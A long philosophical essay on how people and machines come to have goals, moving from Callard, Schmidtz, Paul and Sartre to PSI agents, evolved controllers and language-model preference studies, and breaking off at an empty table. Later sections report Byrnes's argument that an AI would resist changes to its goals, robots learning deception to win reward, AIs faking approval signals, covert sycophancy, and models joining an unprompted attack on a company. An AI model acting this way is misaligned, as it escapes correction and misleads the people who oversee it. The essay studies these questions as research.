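But someone can exploit an innate need instead of planting a new one. Imagine a man who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody. Members of a cult learn this and take turns befriending him, and within a year he has given them his savings. They didn't touch his brain, so he is more like the killers with altered surroundings than those with implanted desires. Most people would probably hold him largely responsible for joining. They might change their minds if they learned that the members had also cut him off from his sister, the only person likely to ask him whether he was sure.

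## The student learning to love music: choosing a goal one does not yet have

Some people, unlike the man in the cult, set out to change what they care about. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though it mostly bores her now. If the class works, she will have a new final goal because she set out to acquire it.

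Callard thinks this is puzzling. If the student already values music for its own sake, she has nothing to acquire. If she doesn't, the value of music can't motivate her to go to class, because she doesn't see it yet. In the interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Callard agrees that her problem resembles one in Plato's *Meno*. Meno argues that nobody can inquire into anything, because a person doesn't need to look for what he knows and wouldn't know how to look for what he doesn't.

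To show that a student can want more than a good grade, Callard contrasts two students. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) calls them Brad and Jane. Both want good grades, but Brad would be happy to get one without ever caring about music. Jane would refuse any method that didn't also help her appreciate it, so if a friend offered them the exam answers, only Brad would memorise them. But Jane doesn't love music yet. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and imagines walking into a concert hall as someone who understands the music.

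### A reason with two faces

Callard answers that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a provisional reason that stands in for a better one she hopes to have later. One part of this reason concerns the person Jane is trying to become. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she may say that classical music is one of the great achievements of civilisation, but she can't say much more, and the words sound a little hollow even to her. The other part consists of things that already appeal to her. Callard admits that some of these are embarrassing, such as admiring the other people in the class or thinking that people will like her more.

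Callard doesn't think these are two separate reasons. If Jane mentioned only the greatness of music, she would be claiming a love she doesn't have, and if she mentioned only her grade, she would be describing Brad. Someone who had both as separate reasons would already love music, so it would be odd for her to take a class on how to appreciate it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard adds that a person with a reason like Jane's knows her appreciation is defective and feels she ought to improve it.

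Callard calls what Jane is doing aspiration. She distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person pursues something large that she already values, and from changing oneself to suit one's existing values. Callard once gave up vegetarianism because she kept refusing her relatives' cooking in Hungary and wanted to be a good guest. She taught herself to enjoy meat, but she had already valued hospitality. People can also change without trying to. Someone whose flatmate plays Brahms every evening might find after a year that she likes it. Jane's case is different because she sees some reason to change and acts on it.

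An ambitious person may need help to reach her goal, but Callard thinks an aspiring one also needs help to understand what the goal is. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, offers the blues musician Paul Pena as a counterexample. Pena came across the music of Tuva, in southern Siberia, and taught himself both its throat singing and its language. He didn't need a class, but he did need Tuvan singers to listen to, so he still depended on other people for the goal.

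### Does Jane need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas doubts it. He used to hate running and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, so he kept going and tried to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he hadn't known about, such as holding to his course when he was tired. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons changed over time.

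Wolfson objects that Callard's student barely seems to want music. He instead imagines a student who hears a piece that baffles and intrigues her, or who watches friends listening intently and suspects that they hear something she doesn't. This student can explain why she is taking the class. She likes what she has heard and thinks there is more in it.

Callard objects that a faint liking for music explains why Jane would satisfy that liking, perhaps by leaving the radio on, but not why she would want to like music more. Katsafanas grants that a single desire can't explain this, but points out that nobody acts on a single desire. Jane is also curious, respects people who love music and is dissatisfied with herself. Katsafanas's account seems better, because it explains what she does without introducing a new kind of reason. The puzzle depended on treating valuing as all or nothing, when a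 person can value something a little and want to value it more.

Jane is choosing a goal on either account. But if her other desires explain so much of her choice, a defender of innate drives will want to know whether one of them is the need to belong, and whether that need explains the choice entirely.

### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Jane can come to love music because of her other desires without loving it as a means to satisfying them. Schmidtz (2008) explains how this can happen in *Choosing Ends*, first published in 1994. As a teenager, his character Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she badly wants to do something. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

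Kate's first goal was to find another goal. Schmidtz calls this a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, but she now pursues it for its own sake. Schmidtz makes the same point about his own work. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it would be strange to conclude that he must lose all desire to write when he retires.

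One could object that Kate still wants to have a career, so surgery is still her means to having one. Schmidtz replies by comparing her career to a parked car. He values his car all the time, but he has to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Kate likewise still values having a career, but once she has one, she no longer pursues getting one. If she had wanted surgery only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But when she achieves her goal of settling on a career, she still has surgery as a goal to pursue.

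Schmidtz then asks where the wish for a career comes from, and his answer starts with a drive that nobody chose:

1. Kate wants to survive, as a matter of biology.
2. People with nothing to live for can lose the will to survive, so she has a reason to find something to live for.
3. A career would be something to live for, so she has a reason to settle on one.
4. She settles on surgery and comes to care about it for its own sake.
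5. She now has a further reason to survive, which is to go on being a surgeon.

Schmidtz compares the original drive to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. He says a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom could serve the same purpose, and the need to belong presumably could too. He claims only that goals can develop this way, not that everybody's do. That is enough to show that a person can start from a drive she didn't choose and still have reasons to choose a goal she later pursues for its own sake.

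But his circle of reasons doesn't show that the goal is good. The man in the cult might have been close to despair before he joined. Serving the leader gives him something to live for, and staying alive lets him go on serving. The circle also doesn't explain why Kate should pick surgery, since law or carpentry would have given her a career too. To choose between them, she needs some idea of what each life would be like.

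### Lives that nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some of the most important choices, nobody can get such an idea in advance. According to Daniel Villiger's overview of the debate, Paul argues that a new experience can teach people something they couldn't have learned without it, and can also radically change their point of view. The change in point of view isn't always an improvement. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and others more callous.

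Paul's main example is having a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that people who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them do not decide rationally, whatever they choose. The Crooked Timber blog post *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013) considers two ways around this. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. But if bitterly regretting a child is worse than not having one, under this rule everybody should remain childless, including Suzy, who thinks she would love to have a baby. The other is for Suzy to ask parents who resemble her. But some parents are delighted and others aren't, and she can't know which of them she resembles in the way that matters until she has had a child herself.

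Another problem with the testimony of people who have already changed is that the change itself may be why they approve of it. In the talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, a humane one that drinks only the blood of farm animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is wonderful, but they may like it only because becoming vampires changed what they like. The same may be true of music lovers who assure Jane that learning to love music is worth the effort.

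Jane has an advantage over the future vampire, because she can try a little music at a time. If she is still bored after three weeks, she can drop the class and will have lost only a few evenings. Callard thinks would-be parents can do something similar, by babysitting or talking to their own parents. Wolfson agrees that these experiences help, but points out that a babysitter can go home. He is right that this is a large difference, and Paul's argument is much stronger for parenthood than for music.

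In her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests that a person can still choose a new life because she wants to discover what it is like, without predicting that she will enjoy it. Jane can choose this way because she can be curious about music before she loves it. According to *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the assumption that people decide to be different and the change then happens by itself. Jane has to keep working to love music, and she learns more about what she is choosing as she goes.

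### A young man and his mother

Some choices can't be tried out first. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1945, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had come to him for advice during the German occupation. The Germans had killed the student's brother in 1940, and the student wanted to join the Free French forces in England. But his mother, who had quarrelled with his father, lived only for her remaining son. If he left, he might never reach England, and she would be in despair. Sartre thought no moral rule could settle the matter. The student's feelings couldn't settle it either, because he could prove that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him that he was free, and so had to choose.

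If values came only from choices like this, people would create their goals out of nothing. In the 1970s the philosopher Charles Taylor objected that the young man is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he chooses. If his own choice gave them those claims, he could end his dilemma by deciding that one of them didn't matter. Nobody would be torn like this between looking after his mother and going to the seaside. Taylor also thought that if the young man had no basis for deciding, he wouldn't be choosing, but only finding himself doing one thing or the other.

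Taylor seems right about where the claims come from. But Sartre can still say that nothing ranks them, and that caring about both doesn't tell the young man what to do. The philosopher Ruth Chang has an account of how someone could choose in this position. Suppose Jane can't decide between the music class and one on Chinese painting, and the offer of a free coffee at the music class doesn't settle it. If the classes were exactly equally good, the coffee should settle it, so they can't be equal, even though neither is better. Chang says that such options are "on a par", and that a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a new reason to pursue it. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that lead to an experience that changes someone from choices that change her through the act of choosing, and a commitment of this kind is the second type.

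Chang thinks that people can create a reason by committing to something only when their other reasons don't settle the choice, so they can't create reasons to do whatever they like. A milder form of Taylor's objection still applies. If the young man can give himself a reason to stay by committing himself on Monday, it isn't clear why he can't take it back on Tuesday. Part of the answer may be that commitments have consequences. After a month at home, his mother relies on him and he has told his friends to leave without him. These are ordinary reasons to stay, though, and in practice it is hard to tell how much of his reason comes from the commitment and how much from what he has done because of it.

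Jane doesn't create her reasons from nothing either. If she commits herself to music, it is because music already had some appeal.

### After the quartet breaks up

A defender of innate drives can say that Jane was attracted by the company. Suppose her flatmates play in a string quartet and talk about Schubert at breakfast, and she has nothing to say. On this view, she wants to belong with them and has to learn to love music to do so.

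Callard concedes some of this. She lists being liked among the things that might get a student to class, and says that people learn to value things by imitating others. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's examples involve people who have somebody to copy. So the need to belong may well explain why Jane chose music over Chinese painting.

The need to belong would explain everything if she wanted music only as a means of belonging. In that case, she should be as happy to pass for a music lover as to become one. If a website could teach her to say clever things about Schubert at breakfast, she would read it instead of listening to the music. Her tastes should also follow her flatmates'. If they think Rachmaninov is vulgar, she should either dislike him or not bother to find out whether she likes him. And when she no longer wants their company, she should stop listening, just as Kate would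 have stopped operating if she had wanted only prestige.

Suppose instead that after two years the quartet breaks up in a quarrel. Jane moves to a town where she knows nobody, and her new colleagues talk about football. On Sunday evenings she listens to Rachmaninov alone. When a pianist she likes plays two hours away, she takes the train there and back without telling anyone. It is now very hard to argue that she listens in order to belong with her old flatmates. Habit might explain why she still listens on Sundays, but not why she travels two hours to a concert.

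A defender could still say that she is imagining her flatmates' approval, as Byrnes's account allows, or hoping to meet new musical friends. But she is unlikely to be imagining their approval if she no longer respects them and they never approved of Rachmaninov. If she were hoping to make friends, we would expect her to talk to people at the concert, or at least join a local choir when invited. If she does neither, the defender needs some other evidence that she is looking for company.

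If Jane had stopped listening after the quarrel, this wouldn't have proved that music was only a means. She might have loved it but found that every quartet now reminded her of the argument. To find out, she would have to try again when she was less upset. A person can also pursue something both for its own sake and as a means, as Schmidtz points out, so for two years Jane may have loved both Schubert and having something to say at breakfast.

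Even on that Sunday evening, she isn't the ultimate source of her love of music, since she took the class out of curiosity and loneliness she hadn't chosen. She decided to enrol, to stay after a dull fourth week and to play the slow movement again because her teacher had told her to listen to the cello, but there was no moment when she decided to love music and then did. Schmidtz describes falling in love with a person similarly, as growing into a commitment step by step.

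The man in the cult also changed step by step, with other people's help, but nobody he still saw was likely to question the change. Jane, by contrast, can read critics who find Schubert tedious, argue with her teacher and leave. Callard herself started a doctorate in classics at Berkeley. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. She had begun to see what was good about that life when she gave it up and became a philosopher instead.

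## An artificial agent built with needs

Jane already had curiosity and loneliness to build on when she set out to love music. A machine starts with whatever its designers give it, and some designers have given machines a need for company.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg have worked for over forty years on PSI theory, a model of the mind precise enough to run as a computer program. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* lists the human needs in the theory: existential needs (such as food and avoiding pain), sexuality, affiliation, certainty (being able to predict events) and competence (being able to control them). Affiliation is a need for positive signals from others, such as a smile. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach extended the theory in a system called MicroPsi, which adds other social needs, such as status. According to *From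 Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which compares several designs for artificial minds, MicroPsi has the most detailed account of where an agent's goals come from.

### How a lonely agent finds a friend

Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, put PSI agents in a simulated grassland with patches of food. Each need works like a leaking tank with a preferred level, similar to the set point for company in isolated mice. One cycle goes as follows, with invented levels and expectations:

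1. An agent has been alone for a while, and its affiliation has leaked from a preferred level of 0.9 to 0.5. It is short by 0.4. Its energy is short by only 0.1.
2. The agent multiplies each shortage by a fixed weight, which is 3 for avoiding pain, 2 for energy and 1 for each of the other needs. Affiliation now counts for 0.4 and energy for 0.2.
3. It combines these needs with plans that might satisfy them. Suppose it expects 0.5 units of affiliation from talking to a friend and 0.5 units of energy from looking for food. Multiplying gives 0.2 for talking and 0.1 for food.
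4. It multiplies these by its confidence, which is the average of its competence level and the plan's estimated chance of success. If that is 0.7 for both plans, talking scores 0.14 and food 0.07. The higher score wins, but a new motive must beat the current one by more than 0.02, which stops the agent from dithering.
5. It walks over to a friend and offers to exchange information about the map. If the friend agrees, the agent's affiliation rises.
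6. The agent updates what it expects from this plan. Its opinion of the friend, on a scale from −1 to 1, goes up by 0.1, and it also associates the satisfaction with the place where they met and, more weakly, with places nearby.

The last step makes the agent's goals more specific. Friends with higher scores provide more affiliation, so the agent comes to prefer the ones it already knows. Bach describes similar learning in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*. In MicroPsi, a pleasure signal occurs when a need moves towards its target, and this signal reinforces what the agent did.

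Earlier PSI programs were less social. Dörner, Levi and colleagues reported in *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI* that their program could move around in almost any environment and look after its own needs, and they planned to add social needs. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a 2011 doctoral thesis in which Cai Zhenhua tried Bach's model of emotion in simple virtual agents exploring a 3D world.

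Volkmer and Alsabah ran each of three scenarios nine times. When there was only one group, some agents began by attacking their neighbours, because a successful attack gave them more competence than any other action did. But they lost affiliation and their victims fought back, so they soon turned to healing the injured. Later the agents settled into pairs. Two friends would stay near a food patch exchanging information, and when one got hungry, the other followed it to the food. The agents exchanged information about places far more often than about other agents, and Volkmer and Alsabah could not explain why.

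Sometimes a pair turned away a third agent that tried to join them. Each rejection lowered the third agent's certainty and competence, and after enough rejections it might attack. The excluded people who gave strangers too much hot sauce behaved similarly, perhaps to regain a sense of control. But Volkmer and Alsabah designed the agents so that rejection would lower competence and a successful attack would raise it. Their simulation shows that such a mechanism could make rejected agents aggressive, but it doesn't show that people have this mechanism.

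The other scenarios included a rival group. When the groups started out very hostile, friendships between them formed in four of the nine runs, typically when an agent short of affiliation met a rival and nobody else was in sight. When the groups were only moderately hostile, such friendships formed in every run. Baumeister and Leary had likewise thought that a person who lacks company will accept substitutes. The researchers had hard-coded every plan the agents could choose, so the agents did not invent any of the actions involved.

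The means reading of the projection claim is true of these agents. If an agent's affiliation, certainty and competence were all at their preferred levels, visiting a friend would score zero unless something made it urgent. The young surgeon kept practising her knots after surgery had stopped bringing her acceptance, but nothing in this formula would let an agent do the same. This limit comes from the formula, which its designers could have written differently. Even in these agents, the need to belong has half the weight of energy, so it doesn't come first. Frankfurt would call such an agent a wanton, because it has no preference about which of its motives should win.

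### A controller that nobody rewarded

PSI agents get their needs from a designer, whereas humans got theirs from natural selection. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tried something closer to the human case. "Id" is Freud's term for the part of the mind that contains its drives.

His simulated bacterium moves around a dish with two sources, one of which has food. A controller turns what the bacterium senses into movement. In the experiments with sensors, the controller consists of twenty numbers. Each controller has a clock that runs twenty times slower near food. When its time runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller replaces it in the same body. Controllers that stay near food therefore last longer and leave more copies. They receive no reward for finding food and cannot observe how much time they have left.

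Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages of controllers in parallel under each condition and repeated this with three random seeds. He used three worlds:

- **A world with good guidance.** A separate command already pushed the bacterium towards the moving food. Selection added a nearly constant backward push, which kept the body from turning and left it just inside the food region. The push didn't depend on the sensors at all.
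- **A world with outdated guidance.** The food could move without the guidance catching up, so the same trick no longer worked well. The share of time spent near food rose from 0.034 to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 with the three seeds. The best constant push reached only 0.405, and a sensing controller that Shkolnikov built by hand reached 0.674. Removing the signal for the direction of the food sharply reduced performance.
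- **A world with reversed sensors.** After controllers had learned to use this signal, Shkolnikov swapped left and right. Populations that could no longer mutate then spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Those that could still mutate recovered to above 0.405 with every seed.

The first world is a good reason not to infer a desire from what behaviour achieves. The bacterium stayed near food, but an inanimate object can do that too. In the second world, the bacterium had to respond to where the food was, which is a better reason to say that it was seeking food. But a single controller still never learned from experience. After the reversal, it would keep steering the wrong way until its time ran out, while the population adapted through mutation.

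Shkolnikov concedes that persistence acts as a fitness criterion for the population. He claims only that the active controller receives no objective or reward to direct its behavior. He also chose what would make controllers persist; he could instead have slowed the clock in an empty corner of the dish. Despite the 2,048 lineages, he counts only three independent results, because lineages in the same run share a world and a stream of random numbers.

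Selecting controllers for persistence doesn't give them the goal of persisting, just as the father who gets up for his feverish daughter isn't trying to spread his genes. Shkolnikov says that his results don't establish self-preservation by an individual controller. He proposes connecting a much larger version of the controller to a language model, but he hasn't tested this. The language model would handle the reasoning, and the "id" would determine what to keep pursuing.

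### Robots that set their own tasks

Some robots choose what to work on. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate signals from novelty, surprise or improving competence, and use these signals to discover goals to practise.

Suppose a robot arm measures how much it is improving. Over a hundred attempts at stacking blocks, its failures fall from 50 to 30, while its failures at pushing a ball fall from 2 to 1. It has improved more at stacking, so it practises stacking. A robot rewarded for surprise alone might stare forever at television static, because it can never predict the next picture. Rewarding improvement avoids this problem, because the robot isn't getting any better at predicting static.

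The arm's designers decided that it would look for improvement, though nobody told it to stack blocks. Van Lier and colleagues say such a robot has the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. In their account, only human or full autonomy includes setting final goals.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that acts in a simulated home without instructions. A language model proposes sub-goals and criticises its own proposals, and a separate planning program works out the actions. To choose between sub-goals, the agent multiplies each one's expected effect on its values by the weight it gives those values. For example, steadying a wobbling vase might add 3 units of security, and cleaning up might add 4 of stewardship (looking after the home). With weights of 0.6 for security and 0.4 for stewardship, the agent steadies the vase, which scores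 1.8 against 1.6 for cleaning. Swapping the weights makes it clean up instead, by 2.4 to 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues adapted seven values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values and gave the agent a fixed weight for each. They left out tradition, which they connect with cultural belonging, because the agent lives alone. They report that it behaved more coherently over long periods than agents that followed instructions or satisfied simple needs. But one of their measures was total value gained, which they had designed the agent to maximise.

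People have fixed starting points too, so the bigger difference may be what happens to the goals afterwards. If improvement is all that motivates the arm, it should stop choosing stacking tasks once it can't get any better at them. Jane, by contrast, might play the same Schubert record for thirty years. Choosing its own tasks isn't enough for the arm to keep a goal after the original reward has gone, but a designer could give it a way to do so.

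### Something to lose

None of these machines can be harmed in the way an animal can, and some people think this is why they don't really want anything. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked what would allow a machine to care about what it does, and proposed building robots from soft materials with many internal sensors. These robots would have to keep their bodies within safe limits. Feelings help living creatures do this, and Man and Damasio thought that vulnerable robots might develop something equivalent.

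Enactive theorists, who hold that minds arise from a creature's active dealings with its surroundings, make a more general argument. They say an organism must constantly maintain itself, so its actions can succeed or fail from its own point of view (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*). A bacterium that swims away from sugar has made a mistake because it needs sugar to survive, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph has made one only because somebody wanted the right label.

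Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its standards come from itself. A PSI agent can evaluate its behaviour, but Volkmer and Alsabah supplied the standards. They modelled starvation by making an agent with no energy lose a point of health at every step, but an enactive theorist can reply that this only lowers one number when another reaches zero. Shkolnikov's controllers stop existing if they stay away from food, but they don't build or repair themselves, and the body carries on unharmed under the next controller.

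The biologist Daniel McShea is less concerned with survival. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that only does logic can't want anything. He thinks all goal-directed systems work in a similar way: a small entity moves within a larger field that directs it, but is independent enough to stray and return. A bacterium following a trail of sugar is a simple example. In human wanting, a larger neural field would direct something in the brain that produces behaviour. McShea allows that a computer could in principle simulate such a field, though he suspects that new hardware would work better. His argument doesn't rule out wants in a machine that could never be hurt.

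On the functional view, a system can want something simply by regulating itself in the right way. Shkolnikov uses "agency" in roughly this sense, for lasting control that adapts to its consequences, and makes no claim about what the system experiences. The functional view makes wanting depend on how a system works rather than on whether it is in danger. A hospital patient on a drip may be getting all the nutrition she needs and still want breakfast. Two identical robots might likewise run the same program to search for a charging socket. One will be destroyed if its battery runs out, but an engineer is secretly ready to recharge the other. It would be strange if only the first wanted to find the socket, since nothing inside them is different.

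A defender of vulnerability can say, probably correctly, that the patient's hunger developed in a body that once needed to eat. But this is a claim about how her desire began, like Boden's claim about the surgeon. People also want things that have nothing to do with keeping themselves alive. For example, a dying woman may want her two sons to make up after her funeral.

Self-maintenance isn't sufficient for wanting either. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it doesn't want wax. The enactive philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo has argued that an organism must also monitor its condition and adjust its behaviour before it is in danger. This requirement excludes the flame, but only by adding regulation, which is what matters on the functional view.

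The thermostat is a problem for the functional view, because it regulates a room's temperature but surely doesn't want the room warm. A PSI agent does much more. It weighs several needs, tries another plan when one fails and learns whom to look for. If a desire were only a disposition to bring something about, it would be fairly plausible to say that the agent desires company. But a person with a desire is usually also pleased when it is satisfied, and calling a number a "pleasure signal" doesn't show that the agent enjoys anything. The functional view convincingly explains what moves an agent to act, but it doesn't answer Boden's objection about feeling.

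### Should a machine want approval?

A machine's needs may also affect whether it lets people change its goals. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Steven Byrnes argued that humans let others change their goals largely because of Approval Reward, the innate reward he thinks people get when others seem to think well of them.

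He starts with an AI that lacks it and can plan ahead. Suppose the AI wants to cure cancer. If someone changed that goal tomorrow, the AI would stop working on a cure, and a cure would become less likely. The AI therefore has a reason to keep its goal and to resist anyone who tries to change it. This argument applies to almost any goal about the future.

People often feel differently. A student who wanted to be a banker at eighteen may be glad at thirty that she now wants to teach. On Byrnes's account of endorsement, she will usually be happy to change if her friends and idols admire people who grow and change their minds, and nothing in this process especially protects her old goals.

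But people do protect some of their goals. The nurse would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her patients' thanks, and few parents would take one that stopped them loving their children. Byrnes could say that their friends would be horrified if they did. A better test is a community that admires giving up a common desire. A novice in a monastery may work for years to stop wanting praise, which suggests that approval can sometimes turn people against their own desires. Byrnes also allows exceptions, such as someone who wants to impress a particular person next year and so has a reason to keep that desire until then.

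If Approval Reward makes people open to correction and willing to follow norms when nobody is watching, giving it to an AI might have the same effect. PSI's need for affiliation probably wouldn't be enough, because it responds to signals the agent receives. A clever enough agent could satisfy the need by faking those signals or tricking people into sending them. Byrnes makes a similar point about a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them, and to be deceptive when that helps. On his account, Approval Reward is different because it responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, including how the person imagines they would look to someone else.

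Nobody knows how to build this. Byrnes says that researchers haven't worked out all the details even in humans, and that an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. He expects AIs that learn mainly from rewards to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which competition might discourage. When a reader worried that an AI might fool people into approving of it or tamper with its own sense of approval, Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" too, but no proof that the idea would fail.

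Another reader claimed that he had replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character of his choosing, and had then begun to feel proud of selfish acts and hardly affected by the deaths of people he loved. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it points to a real difficulty, because an AI that could edit its own memory might be able to make a similar replacement. The accountant was a small boy when he came to adore his grandmother, and he couldn't have exchanged her for someone who liked flatterers.

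## Language models: does training produce desires?

Volkmer and Alsabah gave their simulated agents a need for companionship. Nobody gave language models such a need. They are programs that continue text, and whatever goals they have come from training. Yet models now choose some tasks over others when given a choice, and in July 2026 several hundred of them took part in an attack on a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Whether they wanted anything depends partly on what training does and partly on what a desire is.

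### From prediction to persistence

Developers typically train a model in three stages:

1. **Prediction.** The model goes through a vast amount of text, most of it by people, and predicts each next word. Given "I haven't spoken to anyone for a week and I feel so", it might at first give "lonely" a probability of 0.0001. After each guess, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that really came next more likely. After enough text, "lonely" might get 0.6.
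2. **Ratings.** People compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the model towards answers that this second program scores highly.
3. **Success at tasks.** The model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test. If an attempt succeeds, the adjustment makes the steps in that attempt more likely.

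In the first stage of training, a model learns without a drive behind it. A child has usually felt lonely before she learns the word, but the model learns only how people use it. Isolated mice looked for more company the longer they had been alone. A model's weights are the same after a month without a user as after a minute, so no shortage of company can build up. If the model writes that it missed someone, this is probably because people write that when they meet again. A developer could add a need for company, but a model can learn to write about loneliness without one.

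The second stage is more like the friend's smile in shard theory, because a good score strengthens whatever led to it. But the brain of the girl who counted the stairs responded to her mother's face before she learned anything about counting. The model has no such response of its own, since the score comes from a separate program. Developers can also stop the scoring before they release the model, and the model may keep flattering people long after the rewards have stopped.

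The third stage has something in common with natural selection. Attempts that continue after a setback succeed more often, so the training strengthens persistence without anyone having to tell the model to persist.

### Rankings without circles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for circular preferences in the choices of 23 language models. If a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, her preferences are circular, and it is hard to say what she would like to drink. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

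A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would form circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

The team also tried to summarise each model's choices with a set of scores. Every outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is then

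P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if the parrot has an average of 1.5, a new mug has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better such scores predicted choices that the team had held back.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American ones and ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. Larger models from different companies had more similar rankings, which the team attributes to their probably having learned from much of the same text.

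Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The experiments show that the choices weren't random, but rankings can be consistent without any desire behind them. The star ratings in a hotel guide never contradict one another either, and the guide doesn't want anything. The team also asked some open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a little closer to acting on a preference, though the models were only saying what they would do.

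### Writing for a different audience

The team had checked that rewording or translating the questions made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models to make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with the models' choices when asked the question alone.

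In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For about 77 per cent of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of the jobs. All five ranked poorer countries higher in the video script than they did on average, and lower when they got the bare question. The rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced of the five, changed the most.

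The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one country as worth four in another, a change of that size would raise the four to about ten or lower it to less than two. This makes it hard to take the figure for Japanese and American lives as a fact about what GPT-4o values in general.

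People also say different things to different audiences, but the man who liked reading and solitary walks enjoyed both, whichever his friends admired. It isn't clear which job, if any, reveals a language model's real preferences. Trhlik and colleagues argue that even asking the question without assigning a job is just one more context. Training on prediction could explain why the model's answers change with context, because a model that has learned how Reddit users and journalists write has also learned what each group tends to prefer.

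### From choosing to doing

A model doesn't have to act on a choice between imaginary outcomes, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose between doing a task once and doing twice as much of it. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. With answer length held equal, models chose the smaller amount of work more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

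In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. The researchers had also let the models write about anything they liked, and 84 per cent of the resulting essays were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence. They then wrote questions that would call for essays like these, and nearly all the models chose them over almost anything a real person had asked.

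Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", and say that models seem to have private preferences in roughly the way that individual people do. Companies that sell AI for dull office work have no obvious reason to train it to avoid that work, but training could have produced the preference unintentionally. The leisure result may mean only that a model tends to pick the question whose answer it is already most likely to write. Models may also have learned the preference from human writing, where boredom is a common subject. The researchers couldn't test the models before their later stages of training, so they couldn't tell which stage had produced the preferences.

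A desire should also affect how hard its owner tries. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the coherent rankings in seven models. Their fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

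The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions. The table gives the share of comparisons that the changed version won, leaving out ties:

| Change to the instructions | Share won |
|---|---|
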